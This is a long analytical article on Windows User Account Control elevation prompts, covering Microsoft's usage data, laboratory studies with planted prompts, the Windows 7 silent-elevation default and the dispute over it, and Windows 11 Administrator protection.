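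If every user was perfectly careful and total prompts fell by about a third, from 1,000 to 660, in line with the share of sessions with a prompt, Fathi's percentages would mean that unwanted requests fell 46%, from 110 to about 59, and legitimate ones fell 32%, from 890 to about 601. Neither fall is implausible, so the approval rate could have risen without users forming a lasting habit of approving prompts.

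Merging prompts could have lowered the approval rate. If an installation previously took two prompts, a user who wanted to install had to approve both, but one who did not could cancel at the first. With 90 wanted installations and 10 unwanted ones, that gives 180 approvals and 10 refusals, an approval rate of about 95%. With one prompt per installation, the same decisions give 90%. Fathi did not report how often SP1 merged prompts, so his 91% cannot be corrected for this effect.

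Habit and a higher share of legitimate requests could both have contributed. To separate their effects, Microsoft would have needed to know which requests users should have refused. Researchers can get this information by planting false prompts themselves.

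## Laboratory studies of what users understood and approved

Microsoft's usage data recorded which button people clicked, but not what they thought the prompt was about or whether they should have approved the request. Laboratory studies can examine both, because researchers can question participants and choose which requests they see.

### Microsoft's tests of the dialog

Microsoft also ran its own tests, which Fathi described in the post that gave the 89% and 91% approval rates. In one study of the Vista prompt, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing it, and some did not remember seeing a dialog. Microsoft then tested new designs for Windows 7, and 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared. Participants liked the new designs because they are simple, highlight verified publishers, show where a file came from and, in the participants'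 words, "ask a meaningful question".

Fathi did not say how many people took part. His percentages could have come from as few as eight people in the Vista test and six in the test of the new designs. In that case, one person in the Vista test and five in the other could explain the prompt. Even with groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about one time in 40, so the difference is probably real.

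The reason for the improvement is less clear. Participants could have read the answer off the new dialogs if Microsoft asked about them while they were still on the screen, but asked about the Vista dialog after it had closed. Fathi did not describe the procedures in enough detail to rule this out. The new designs also had the advantage of being unfamiliar, whereas anyone who used Vista at home had already dismissed its prompt many times. Some of the improvement might have worn off once Windows 7 users got used to the new dialog.

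Fathi also did not report whether participants made better decisions. Someone who says "Windows is asking because I'm installing this screen saver" has understood the prompt, but may still approve a screen saver that contains malware. To find out whether the new designs made people safer, Microsoft would have had to include requests that participants should refuse, and count the refusals.

### Planted prompts on people's own laptops

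Three researchers at the University of British Columbia included planted prompts, which are false or dangerous requests inserted to see whether users refuse them. Users should refuse them all, so the share they refuse is the detection rate. Researchers later used planted prompts to test people supervising AI coding agents.

*Investigating user account control practices* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) first reported on Vista users, most of whom did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully. The full study, which the researchers presented at that year's Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, had 45 participants, 30 with Windows Vista and 15 with Windows 7. Participants brought their own laptops, so the researchers could see which type of account each person used and whether they had left UAC on. They did realistic tasks that triggered genuine elevation prompts, and they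 also saw prompts the researchers had planted. The researchers then interviewed each participant about what they had done and why.

All 45 participants used an administrator account. Motiee reported in her 2011 thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation*, that 91% did not know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator one. Microsoft had hoped that UAC would get more people to work as standard users, but these participants knew only that a standard account would restrict them.

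Nine of the 45 participants (20%) had turned UAC off. In Microsoft's data, UAC was off in 12% of sessions. The two figures are compatible, because a sample this small could easily produce 20% if the true share were anywhere from about 11% to 34%.

One of the planted prompts was unrelated to what the participant was doing at the time. Of the 45 participants, 22 (49%) approved it. This understates the approval rate among people with UAC on, because the 45 include nine who had switched it off. According to Motiee's thesis, 69% of participants either had UAC off or responded to its prompts incorrectly. That is 31 people, the sum of the nine and the 22, so the two groups evidently did not overlap. Of the 36 people with UAC on, 22 (about 61%) approved the unrelated prompt and 14 refused it, a detection rate of about 39%.

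Another planted prompt appeared during an installation that the participant had started, and all but two participants approved it. The approval rate was about 95% whether the total was 36 or 45 participants, so the detection rate fell to about 5%.

These figures combine both versions of Windows. The study was too small to compare the versions reliably. With groups of 30 and 15, the approval rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

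### Why the two prompts got different answers

Fourteen participants refused the unrelated planted prompt, but only two refused the one planted during the installation. At least 12 people therefore refused the first and approved the second, so they were not clicking Continue automatically and were paying enough attention to treat the two differently.

Participants most likely judged each prompt by asking themselves whether they had started something that would need approval. A prompt during an installation passed this test, but an unexpected one did not. Microsoft had recommended the same test, which is quick and needs no technical knowledge.

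However, the test does not establish whether a request is safe. Malware can pass it by waiting until the user installs something, as in Russinovich's example of the swapped setup.exe, and so can malicious software that the user chose to download. On the study's figures, an attacker would raise the chance of approval from about 61% to about 95% by timing a request to match an installation.

Approving the prompt during the installation was not necessarily careless. An installer needs administrator rights, and Vista had often shown several prompts for a single action, so an extra one would not have seemed strange. Refusing might also have left the user with a program that did not work. The researchers had also given participants tasks to finish, and refusing could have kept them from doing so.

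The 22 people who approved the unrelated prompt are harder to explain. Some probably approved it reflexively. Others may have thought about it and decided that a background program needed to update itself.

### Whether people behave this way at home

*The challenges of understanding users' security-related knowledge, behaviour, and motivations*, the researchers' paper on the study's method, lists capturing realistic behaviour and generalising the results among their difficulties. Most participants were students, who may install more software than older users and may be more comfortable with computers. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, and could reasonably assume that a university would not damage their laptops.

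The same university's security research group, LERSSE, soon found evidence that this assumption matters. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011) describes the group's attempt to repeat a 2008 study of browser warnings, with a more representative sample and participants' own choice of browser. Participants behaved very differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life, and they attributed the difference to the security of the laboratory. This suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate how readily people take risks. But the comparison relies on self-reports, and participants may have described themselves as more careful than they are.

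Participants in the UAC study used their own laptops, which may have made them more cautious, since a mistake could have affected their own files. The researchers could not reproduce the other conditions of home use, where nobody assigns the tasks.

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment, run on people's own computers. In September 2010, the researchers offered users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, the chance to "get paid to do nothing" if they downloaded a program and ran it for an hour. The researchers did not say what the program did, and participants had no proof that it was harmless. The payment rose each week, from one cent to a dollar.

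Of the people who viewed the task, 22% ran the program when offered one cent and 43% when offered a dollar. In all, 965 people ran it. Each download had a 50% chance of being a version that requested administrator rights, which made Vista and Windows 7 show an elevation prompt. The prompt had no significant effect on whether people ran the program.

There were about 1,700 downloads, roughly 850 of each version. The researchers would probably have detected it if the prompt had reduced the share of people who went on to run the program by about five percentage points. A somewhat larger effect could have gone unnoticed if many participants used Windows XP, which had no elevation prompt, or had turned UAC off. Participants had also clicked through a consent form for a university study, which may have reassured them.

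This result matches the one for the prompt during an installation. These participants had accepted a job, downloaded a program and opened it, so they had just decided to run it when the prompt appeared. Refusing also meant losing the payment.

Christin and colleagues also found that understanding a risk did not stop people from taking it. About 70% of those who completed a survey afterwards knew it was dangerous to run unknown programs from the internet, yet all of them had done so. People paid 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher than those paid less. The researchers concluded that the higher payments had attracted more cautious people, who then ran the program despite their concerns. This makes Microsoft's 83% weaker evidence of better decisions, because users can fully understand a dialog and still approve a program they want.

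### When judging the program is the whole task

People judge software much better when they have no other task. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I'm regretting that I hit run*, gave 36 people a Windows 10 laptop and six programs that appeared to come from colleagues. Three of the programs were real malware that the researchers had made safe to run, but the participants did not know how many were malicious. They had to search for information about each program and decide whether it was malicious, and they could run it if they wished. A third of the participants had no technical background, a third had studied or worked in computing, and a third were security specialists.

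Participants in Lit and colleagues' study correctly identified 88% of the malware, while those in the Canadian study refused about 39% of unrelated planted prompts and about 5% of those that appeared during an installation. Attention may explain part of the gap, though the studies differ in too many ways to attribute all of it to that. Lit and colleagues' participants had been told to look for threats and typically spent four or five minutes on each program, whereas someone who sees an elevation prompt usually wants to get on with another task and answers in seconds.

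This vigilance also led participants to misjudge 38% of the harmless programs as malicious. At the same rates, someone who received 1,000 elevation requests, of which 990 were legitimate and 10 were unwanted, would refuse about nine of the unwanted ones and about 376 of the legitimate ones. Refusing that many legitimate requests would soon make a computer unusable. People would presumably become less suspicious if they knew that dangerous requests were rare, but they would then probably miss more of them.

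Participants without a technical background became suspicious when they saw an elevation prompt or a warning about an unknown publisher. But five of them, and two participants with a computing background, dismissed publisher warnings because they had seen such warnings before. Suspicion of unsigned software worked well in this study because none of the malware was signed and most of the harmless programs were. It would work less well against malware with a valid signature, which criminals can create with a publisher's stolen signing key. Four participants with a computing background did not consider that possibility.

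One piece of malware posed as a printer driver or an Adobe updater and displayed a progress bar while it started mining cryptocurrency in the background. In the first session, 41% of the participants without a technical background identified it as malware, compared with 83% of the specialists. Even people looking for malware were less likely to notice it when the program did what they expected.

In another session, Lit and colleagues provided an improved version of the Windows Task Manager that showed the files each program was opening and the countries it was contacting. Participants then identified 94% of the malware and 66% of the harmless programs. Practice may have contributed, because everyone had this session last. Much of the added information became available only once a program was running. An elevation prompt appears before the program runs, so it could not show that information.

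### Showing users the risk

Motiee concluded from the planted-prompt study that users could benefit from elevation prompts, and made recommendations for improving both the prompts and standard accounts. For her thesis, she then investigated what a prompt should say so that people could assess the risk of an elevation. She took 13 possible pieces of information, mostly suggested by the earlier results, and tested them with 48 participants. They found these six the easiest to understand and the most useful, and preferred them to the others:

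- the program's name;
- where it came from;
- a description of it;
- its digital certificate, which identifies the publisher;
- the changes it would make to the computer;
- the result of an antivirus scan.

The list overlaps with what people liked in Microsoft's new designs, which also showed the file's origin and verified publisher. Two separate groups therefore wanted to know where a program had come from. That information would have helped with some requests that users had not started, such as one from a background program whose name they did not recognise.

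The other information is harder to supply reliably. Windows can read a file's name and check its certificate, but the description usually comes from the program's developer, and a malicious developer can write a reassuring one. The changes a program will make would be the most useful information, but Windows generally cannot predict them before the program runs. Once a program has administrator rights, it does not have to keep to what it declared.

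An antivirus scan helps when it finds something, but users may take a clean result as proof of safety even though new malware can escape detection. Christin and colleagues found malware on 17.6% of the computers that had security software, compared with 11.6% of those without it. They suggested that people with such software may take more risks because they trust it to protect them. Some users might instead have installed the software in response to an infection, so the correlation does not show which came first.

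Motiee proposed a context-based prompt that would show only the information relevant to the request, rather than all six items, and wrote guidelines for choosing it. This was meant to avoid habituation and give people less to read. For example, a prompt for a downloaded installer might give the website it came from and the result of a scan, while a prompt for a Windows setting might state only what would change. The prompts would also look different from one another, which might help keep users' attention.

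The proposal addresses the weakness that the planted prompts exposed. Someone installing a game already knows that they started the installation, so a dialog that only confirms this gives them no new information. If it also showed that the file came from an unfamiliar website, they would have a reason to refuse regardless of when the prompt appeared. But Motiee's second study measured which information people understood, found useful and preferred, not whether it improved their decisions. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the planted prompts with the new dialog and see whether more than two people refused the one that appeared during an installation.

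In *Towards Improving the Efficacy of Windows Security Notifier*, Shrestha, Paudel and colleagues later studied a related Windows notice, which appears when someone installs a program from an unknown publisher. Most of the nine people they interviewed thought the notice was too vague to support an informed decision. In the researchers' alternative, users gave a reason for wanting to ignore the warning, such as not understanding it or having used the program before, and the notice then explained the risk in a way that addressed that reason.

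Participants found this more informative, but the amount of text overwhelmed some of them. The researchers divided it into shorter versions with more pictures, each using a different form of persuasion, and tested them online with 256 people. They concluded that prompting people to reflect could help them understand the risk. Their evidence came from questionnaires about the notices, so it doesn't show whether people would refuse a dangerous program.

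## What Windows 7 changed

Microsoft rewrote the elevation prompt for Windows 7, released in October 2009. To make prompts less frequent, it also had to change what caused them, starting with Windows itself. In his article on Windows 7, Russinovich explained that a prompt from another company's program put pressure on that company, but prompts from Windows did not "educate or encourage" Microsoft to do anything. They only forced users to click a second time, in a dialog that he thought the vast majority did not read.

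### Merged prompts and reworked tasks

A single action in Vista could cause several prompts. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists three kinds of action for which Microsoft merged the prompts in Windows 7: file operations, running installers from Internet Explorer, and installing ActiveX controls. The user still decides whether the action goes ahead, but answers fewer prompts. A beta tester wrote "One notification - not two" in January 2009 in the comments on Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Merging the prompts reduces protection only a little, because someone who has just agreed to run an installer seldom learns anything from a second request.

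Microsoft also reworked tasks so that they no longer needed administrator rights, as it had already done with the time zone in Vista. In Windows 7, a standard user could do these things without a prompt:

- view Windows settings, including those of the firewall;
- refresh the computer's network address, reset the network adapter and run other network repairs;
- pair a Bluetooth device, or change the scale at which the screen displays text and icons;
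- install optional updates from Windows Update, and drivers that came from there or with Windows.

Unlike most of these tasks, installing a bad driver can do a great deal of harm, so Microsoft exempted drivers from prompts only if they came from its own sources. At the strictest Windows 7 setting, connecting a device whose driver was not on Windows Update still caused about as many prompts as in Vista.

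### Silent elevation

Many Windows tools still needed administrator rights, so Microsoft introduced auto-elevation, in which Windows gives a tool those rights without asking the user. This removed prompts only for protected administrators. Standard users still needed an administrator's password to change Windows settings.

An ordinary Windows program had to meet three conditions to gain administrator rights without a prompt. It needed the digital signature that Microsoft uses for code included with Windows, so other Microsoft software, such as Office, did not qualify. It had to be in a folder that standard users cannot change. Microsoft also had to mark it for silent elevation, either in its manifest, as with Task Manager, or on a list built into Windows.

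In 2006, Hiskey used the Management Console, which runs many of Windows's administrative tools, as an example of a tool too risky to exempt from prompts. Windows 7 checked which tool the console was about to load and elevated the console without a prompt only if that tool was on an internal list. The list included nearly all the console tools supplied with Windows.

Microsoft did not let the command prompt elevate silently, since it can run any script and few ordinary users need it with administrator rights. According to Russinovich, the test for these choices was whether an application developer could "inadvertently or trivially depend on administrative rights" by using silent elevation. Microsoft did not want to give developers an easy way to avoid fixing their programs. The test had little to do with how much damage a tool could cause if malware got control of it.

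### Three tasks in Vista and Windows 7

In Vista, a protected administrator who created a folder in Program Files using Windows Explorer, the file manager, had to approve an elevation prompt. Windows 7 elevates this task silently because Explorer and the component that creates the folder are both part of Windows. The task still uses administrator rights, so a mistake can do as much damage as before.

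Windows 7 lets anyone view the current firewall settings. Russinovich listed this among the tasks that Windows 7 opened to standard users, as did Paul Cooke, a Microsoft security director quoted by Computerworld in April 2009. Microsoft had already stopped the firewall page from prompting when opened before it released Vista, so Vista presumably still kept some of the details behind a prompt. At Windows 7's default UAC setting, a protected administrator can also change the firewall settings without a prompt, while a standard user needs an administrator's password.

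The process of installing a downloaded program changed the least. Merging the Internet Explorer prompts reduced the number of questions users had to answer, but they still had to approve administrator rights for other companies' installers because those installers are not part of Windows.

Microsoft's documentation is confusing about prompts for installing software. *What's New in User Account Control* compares Windows 7 with Vista SP1 task by task, and lists "No prompts" for installing or removing software at the default setting. *Changes in User Account Control* has the same entry. That entry cannot be right for most installers, because Russinovich wrote that the default setting treated programs from outside Windows exactly as Vista had.

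### Four settings and a new default

The rewritten dialog had Yes and No buttons in place of Continue and Cancel, and a link to a new settings page where users could reduce the number of prompts. In Microsoft's tests, far more people could explain the new designs than the Vista prompt.

Vista had offered a choice between UAC on and UAC off. The new page had a slider with four positions:

| Setting | A program from outside Windows needs administrator rights | The user changes Windows settings | Prompt uses the secure desktop |
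|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Prompt | Prompt | Yes |
| Notify only when programs try to make changes (default) | Prompt | No prompt | Yes |
| The same, without dimming the screen | Prompt | No prompt | No |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt | No prompts |

The "Always notify" setting matched Vista's behaviour. "Never notify" turned UAC off, so every program an administrator opened had full administrator rights. Internet Explorer also lost its protected mode, which limits what malware in the browser can change. Upgrading from Vista did not carry over UAC settings, so someone who had switched UAC off in Vista would presumably start with the Windows 7 default.

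Microsoft announced Windows 7's default UAC setting in January 2009, after a test with two groups of users. It expected people who saw fewer prompts to be able to "zero in on the key remaining notifications". Prompts for routine changes to their own computers had caused much of the irritation with Vista, and many protected administrators would no longer see them.

Windows 7's default setting exempts requests from prompts based on who made the program rather than what the request could do. One beta tester noticed that an administrator could create another administrator account without a prompt, even though the new account would control the whole computer. A harmless old utility that asked for administrator rights still caused a prompt every time its owner opened it, because a company other than Microsoft had made it. If Microsoft had sorted requests by their possible consequences, Windows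 might have prompted for the new account and not for the utility.

Microsoft described the default setting in Windows 7 as not notifying users when *they* changed Windows settings, but Hiskey had explained in 2006 that Windows could not always tell a person's actions from a program's. One reader of the January announcement asked whether that had changed. Another replied that the secure desktop kept other programs away from the prompt, which was true but did not help when no prompt appeared. Windows could check whether the component making the change was part of Windows. If it was, Windows took that as a sign that the user had asked for the change, which was usually correct.

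### What the claimed reductions counted

Cooke expected "a 29% decrease in UAC prompts compared to Windows Vista", based on beta and internal testing. He also said Microsoft had reduced "16 different points of prompting". Digital Citizen's *Windows 7 vs. Windows Vista* put the reduction at about 67%, but these figures measure different things.

The 29% refers to prompts that people saw. Cooke did not say whether he meant prompts per session, per day or per computer, or how many people took part. He thought the reduction would be larger once Windows 7 reached "more unsophisticated users", who do not usually test beta software. That is plausible if testers install more programs than most people, because installers still caused prompts.

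Fathi had attributed about 40% of prompts to Windows itself. If the same was true for Cooke's testers and other companies' programs caused as many prompts as before, Microsoft would have had to remove nearly three-quarters of Windows's own prompts to reduce the total by 29%. Removing all of them would have reduced it by about 40%, so any larger reduction would have required fewer prompts from other companies' software.

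The 16 prompting points are places in Windows where a prompt could appear. Cooke's examples included installing operating-system updates as a standard user and viewing firewall settings. The count gives each place equal weight, regardless of how many prompts it caused.

Digital Citizen's reviewer tried 17 kinds of task that could require administrator rights, using the default settings of Vista and Windows 7. All 17 caused a prompt in Vista, compared with 5.5 in Windows 7. He counted uninstalling programs as half a task in Windows 7 because only one of the programs he removed, Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in, caused a prompt.

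The reviewer's results could also depend on how he carried out a task. He opened Vista's Task Scheduler from the Control Panel, which triggered a prompt, but opening it from the Start menu did not. More importantly, he gave installing a program the same weight as configuring parental controls, which many people never do. Someone who saw ten prompts in Vista, seven from installers and three from changes to Windows settings, would see seven in Windows 7, a reduction of 30%. Someone who only changed settings might see none. Cooke's 29% is therefore compatible with the reviewer's 67%, and is probably closer to what a typical user experienced.

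### The dispute over the beta

In late January 2009, the bloggers Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng pointed out that a program could lower the UAC setting in the Windows 7 beta without causing a prompt, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC*. The program could therefore turn off later prompts without warning the user.

Microsoft at first defended the design. In *Update on UAC*, Jon DeVaan objected to the word "vulnerability" because malware would already have to be running on the computer, and no one had shown a way for it to get there without the user's consent. He pointed to the browser and email protections meant to keep it out. People who wanted Vista's behaviour could choose Always notify, which did not have the problem. He also argued that prompts become much less useful as their number grows, so Microsoft had to show most people only the important ones.

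"UAC is not a security boundary," he wrote. He considered prompts most useful before software was installed, and the new default kept those prompts. Once malware was running, prompts had limited effect, because clever malware would avoid doing anything that needed administrator rights. He thought people would be safer with standard accounts.

Russinovich later explained that, early in Vista's development, Microsoft had wanted an impermeable barrier between ordinary programs and those with administrator rights. It dropped the goal because such a barrier would have made Windows harder to use and stopped existing programs from working. For example, people expected a program to keep its settings when it ran with administrator rights, so elevated programs shared settings with ordinary ones. Malware could use these shared settings to influence an elevated program.

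DeVaan was right that the weakness did not let malware onto a computer. But UAC deals almost entirely with programs that are already running, so the same defense would apply to nearly any fault in it. His argument also did not address the narrower complaint of many critics, who accepted the new default and wanted only one more prompt.

They argued that the UAC setting was a special case because it controlled all later prompts. A reader called Thack asked Microsoft to require approval for any change to it, whoever made the change and whatever the current level. He expected little nuisance, since most people would change the setting once, if at all. Another reader said he would not mind if his son's friend took a drink from the fridge, but would want to know if the friend was removing the lock from the bedroom door.

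One commenter doubted that the extra prompt would help, because most installers ask for administrator rights and a malicious one that received them could change the setting directly. This is a good objection for programs that the user has already approved, but it does not apply to a program running with standard rights, which should not be able to turn off the prompt that keeps it from gaining higher rights without the user's approval.

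Later the same day, DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky, who also led Windows development, announced two changes in Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*. The first, which Microsoft had already planned as a bug fix, would prevent ordinary programs from controlling the UAC settings page. The second, a response to the complaints, would make Windows ask for confirmation whenever anyone changed the UAC level. DeVaan and Sinofsky compared this to changing a password, which requires entering the old one.

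This was an "inconsistency" in the model, as Microsoft said, because the default generally exempted changes made through Windows. Microsoft kept the prompt here because the change could turn off all the others. Most people would see it once or never, so it added almost nothing to the number of prompts they had to answer.

The decision left silent elevation in place for other Windows components. Russinovich acknowledged in July that malware could misuse it to get administrator rights, but he considered the new default "no more or less secure" than Always notify, because malware could also exploit elevations that the user approved.

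The Canadian study with planted prompts gives some reason to doubt that the two were equal. More than a third of the participants with UAC on refused the unrelated prompt, whereas silent elevation would have given them nothing to refuse. Russinovich's view fits better with malware that waits for an installation, since almost everyone approved the prompt then. He also thought malware could trigger a request convincing enough to fool even the most careful users.

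### Administrator protection in Windows 11

In 2024 Microsoft announced Administrator protection, a Windows 11 feature designed to remove silent elevation by requiring administrators to authorise every administrative task. By default they do so through Windows Hello, with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, but employers can choose a simple confirmation instead.

The feature also makes Windows run each approved program under a hidden administrator account with its own files and settings, and destroy that account's token when the program ends. This separates much of the shared material that had prevented Microsoft from making UAC a barrier.

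In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a Microsoft engineer posting as spoofy (2025) criticized silent elevation much more harshly than Russinovich had, writing that it had improved the user experience but left "a huge hole in the Windows security model". His team tested Administrator protection against 79 known UAC bypasses and found that it fully or partly blocked 78. This is strong evidence about the known bypasses, though it comes from the company that built the feature, and attackers can look for new ones. Windows also still silently elevates a list of programs at start-up, but only an administrator can add to it.

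The engineer warned that users would see more prompts than before, "though many fewer than the Vista days". He gave no figures, but attributed the drop since Vista to Microsoft's removal of unnecessary elevations. The reworked tasks still need no approval because they don't require administrator rights, but tools that Windows 7 elevated silently now do. Each approval may also take more effort, since entering a PIN takes longer than clicking, though the user learns nothing more about the program.

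An optional update in January 2026 also added a UAC prompt to ordinary Windows, which appears when someone opens the Storage settings page, according to Windows Latest's *KB5074105* (2026). Microsoft had made settings viewable without approval in 2009, but it confirmed that the new prompt was intentional and said it helped ensure that only authorised users could reach system files. Windows Latest also found that, even after the user approved the prompt, the page for deleting temporary files no longer offered to remove old Windows updates, apparently because that page was still running without administrator rights.

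Microsoft began the general release of Administrator protection on 27 August 2026. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), it is available on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11 but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops.

The feature is off by default. In 2024 Microsoft said its goal was to turn it on by default "very soon". It also called the feature a new security boundary, unlike UAC, and promised to fix reported security bugs in it. Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and describe it as making attacks harder, much as Microsoft has described UAC.

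Later monthly updates brought the feature to other Windows 11 computers, still switched off, according to IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren*. The security baselines Microsoft recommends to organisations turn it on. Combining the feature with these baselines caused errors in the policies companies use to manage their computers until Microsoft fixed them with an October update. Microsoft has also confirmed that people without administrator rights may be unable to connect to a protected computer by remote desktop. A Windows 11 computer still elevates approved Windows components without a prompt, as Windows 7 did, unless its owner or employer has turned the feature on.

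## The two-prompt threshold and the field test behind it

Microsoft based the Windows 7 default partly on a field test, which DeVaan described when he defended the design in February 2009. What he called "regular people" had used M3, a build of Windows 7 that preceded the public beta. Half of them had UAC set to Always notify, which matched Vista's behaviour. The other half had the new default, which did not prompt for changes to Windows settings.

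Microsoft also studied people's attitudes to the prompts, and found that those who saw more than two in a session felt that the prompts were irritating and interfered with their use of the computer. With Always notify, 14.9% of sessions (1 in 6.7) had more than two prompts. With the new default, the rate was 4.2% (1 in 24), which is 72% lower.

Both groups used the same build, so the gap cannot come from prompts that Microsoft had merged or removed for everyone. DeVaan wrote that the groups "were set to" their options, which suggests that Microsoft assigned the settings. If people had chosen their own, the gap might have arisen because enthusiasts picked Always notify and also installed more software.

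Microsoft also compared the groups' malware infections by counting how many people in each had machines cleaned by Windows Defender, its anti-spyware program. It found no meaningful difference. The Register (2009) was unimpressed and summed up the company's reasoning as "Better unsecure than inconvenient."

### Prompts come in clusters

The 14.9% is surprisingly high, given that only 33% of Vista sessions had any prompt at all in the data Fathi published. Suppose that prompts arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate in every session. The number in a session then follows the Poisson distribution, in which everything depends on the average, *m*:

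share of sessions with at least one prompt = 1 − e^(−*m*)

share of sessions with more than two = 1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

When *m* is 0.4, the first share is 33% and the second is 0.8%, or about 1 session in 126. The "Always notify" setting produced nearly 19 times as many.

The two figures come from different populations. Fathi's 33% describes Vista users who had volunteered their data and owned their computers for at least three days. DeVaan's groups were trying a test version of a new system, so they probably had programs to install and settings to change. But for independent prompts to put 14.9% of sessions over the threshold, *m* would have to be about 1.33, and 73% of sessions would contain a prompt. Even in Vista's first months, when every owner was new to it, Fathi's figure was 50%, which the formula translates to 3.3% of sessions over the threshold.

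Fathi and DeVaan also defined a session differently. Fathi's ended when the user logged off and DeVaan's when the computer powered down, though neither could last more than a day. On a family computer that stays on all evening, several of Fathi's sessions could fall within one of DeVaan's. But the average DeVaan session would have to contain more than three of Fathi's to explain the difference between their figures, which seems unlikely for most households.

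Clustering is the more likely explanation, and it can happen in two ways. One action can cause several prompts, as in the bursts of about five clicks that one of Fathi's readers described. Some sessions can also be busier than others because the user is setting up a printer or installing a batch of programs. Busy sessions alone could produce the whole pattern. For example, if 22% of sessions average 3.5 prompts and the other 78% average 0.16, then 33% of all sessions have at least one prompt and 14.9% have more than two.

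Merging helps with bursts of prompts, but it does little for someone who installs five programs in an afternoon, because each installation is a separate decision.

### An average and a limit

Microsoft expected prompts to fall by 29%, according to Computerworld. That is much less than DeVaan's 72%, even though it should also have included the savings from merged prompts and reworked tasks. The percentages come from different tests, but they could both be right even for the same people, because DeVaan's figure counts sessions that cross the two-prompt threshold rather than individual prompts.

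The table gives an invented example of 100 sessions, with about a third of them containing a prompt under Always notify.

| Prompts in the session | Sessions, Always notify | Sessions, new default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 82 |
| One | 18 | 3 |
| Two | 0 | 11 |
| Three | 11 | 0 |
| Ten | 4 | 4 |
| **Total prompts** | **91** | **65** |
| **Sessions with more than two** | **15** | **4** |

The total falls by 29%, and the sessions over the threshold fall from 15 to 4, close to the rates DeVaan reported. Only 11 of the 26 removed prompts affected the number of sessions over the threshold. Each came from a session with three prompts, so removing one brought the session down to two.

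Microsoft could instead have removed all 26 from the four sessions with ten prompts, leaving three or four in each. The total would again fall by 29%, but 15 sessions would still have more than two. An average is therefore a poor measure of how often people go over a limit, which has to be found by counting the prompts in each session.

DeVaan's measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts a session with three prompts the same as a session with ten. In the example, the new default does not improve the four worst sessions. The real 1 in 24 could also have included people who faced many prompts, but DeVaan did not report how many they saw.

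### What the threshold measures

DeVaan reported how people felt about the prompts, but not whether they answered them correctly. A user may resent a third prompt and still read it, or approve the first without reading it and feel no irritation. A session with one prompt is well within the threshold, but that prompt may be for an installation, and nearly everyone in the Canadian study approved the planted prompt that appeared during one.

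DeVaan argued that prompts become less useful as their number grows, but he gave no figures for this decline and did not claim that it began after the second prompt.

Habituation also builds up over weeks, as Vance, Jenkins and colleagues found with privacy warnings on phones. The threshold resets with each session, so it doesn't limit this buildup. Someone who sees two prompts a day never crosses it but answers 730 in a year.

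When Microsoft's Michael Howard questioned the complaints about Vista in 2007, he attributed his own two prompts a day to doing "geeky stuff". A third would have put him in the range that people in the later test found irritating.

The threshold may also depend on what the prompts are about. The Always notify group saw prompts for changes they had just made to their own settings, and three of those might annoy people more than three requests from programs they did not recognise. DeVaan gave a single threshold for both groups. He did not say what share of people felt irritated after two, three or four prompts, so irritation may have risen gradually, with two as a convenient cutoff.

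### What the infection comparison could detect

DeVaan did not publish the size of the groups, how long the test lasted, or how many sessions and infections Microsoft counted. These omissions matter fairly little for the difference in prompts. If sessions were independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation even with only 100 sessions in each group, 15 over the threshold in one and 4 in the other. A few people who installed a lot of software could distort a sample that small, but the difference is also in the direction one would expect from a setting that removes prompts.

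Infections are much rarer, so the missing numbers matter more. BeyondTrust's *Windows 7 sees increase in malware infection rate* cites Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2010, when 7.6 of every 1,000 Vista computers were infected. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would have about 8 infections. If the new default doubled the risk, a second group of the same size would have about 15, and a test comparing the two groups would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. For an 80% chance, Microsoft would have needed about 3,000 people in each group, and more to detect a smaller increase.

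Defender was also a poor tool for measuring infections. One of DeVaan's readers, mechBgon, scanned 2,236 malware samples from his archives and reported that Defender recognised 95, about 4%, while Kaspersky's scanner recognised 2,216. His collection was more than a year old and may not have resembled what the test groups encountered. But even if Defender missed only half of the infections, Microsoft would have needed about 6,000 people in each group instead of 3,000. DeVaan accepted the criticism, replying "We only had defender in the sample study", and promised better sources for a study of beta users.

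Another reader asked whether people using M3 were more careful than the general public. DeVaan had called them regular people but did not explain how Microsoft had recruited them. Careful users would have had few infections with either setting, so any difference between the settings would have been even harder to find.

A larger problem is that the comparison counted infected machines, a number the new default was unlikely to change. The groups differed only in the prompts for Windows's own tools, and critics feared that malware already on a computer could misuse those tools. The groups could have equal counts even if each infection did more damage under the new default. Malware that gained administrator rights silently and then disabled Defender might not have been counted.

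The test also took place before attackers had much reason to exploit the new setting. A reader of Microsoft's follow-up post pointed out that someone first had to write malware that exploited it, and would probably wait until Windows 7 was widespread. The test found no difference on a pre-release build, but that was reassuring only about the malware of 2008, most of which was written by people who had never seen silent elevation.

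DeVaan said Microsoft would use the beta to see whether the results held in a much broader group, but the 29% estimate that followed was about prompts rather than infections.

### Did fewer prompts cost security?

Shortly after Windows 7 went on sale, the antivirus company Sophos ran ten malware samples on it with default settings and found that seven worked without a UAC prompt. Microsoft's Paul Cooke replied that most people do not knowingly run malware and that the test had bypassed the browser's download filter (Prince, 2009, *Microsoft Defends Windows 7 Security After Sophos Test*).

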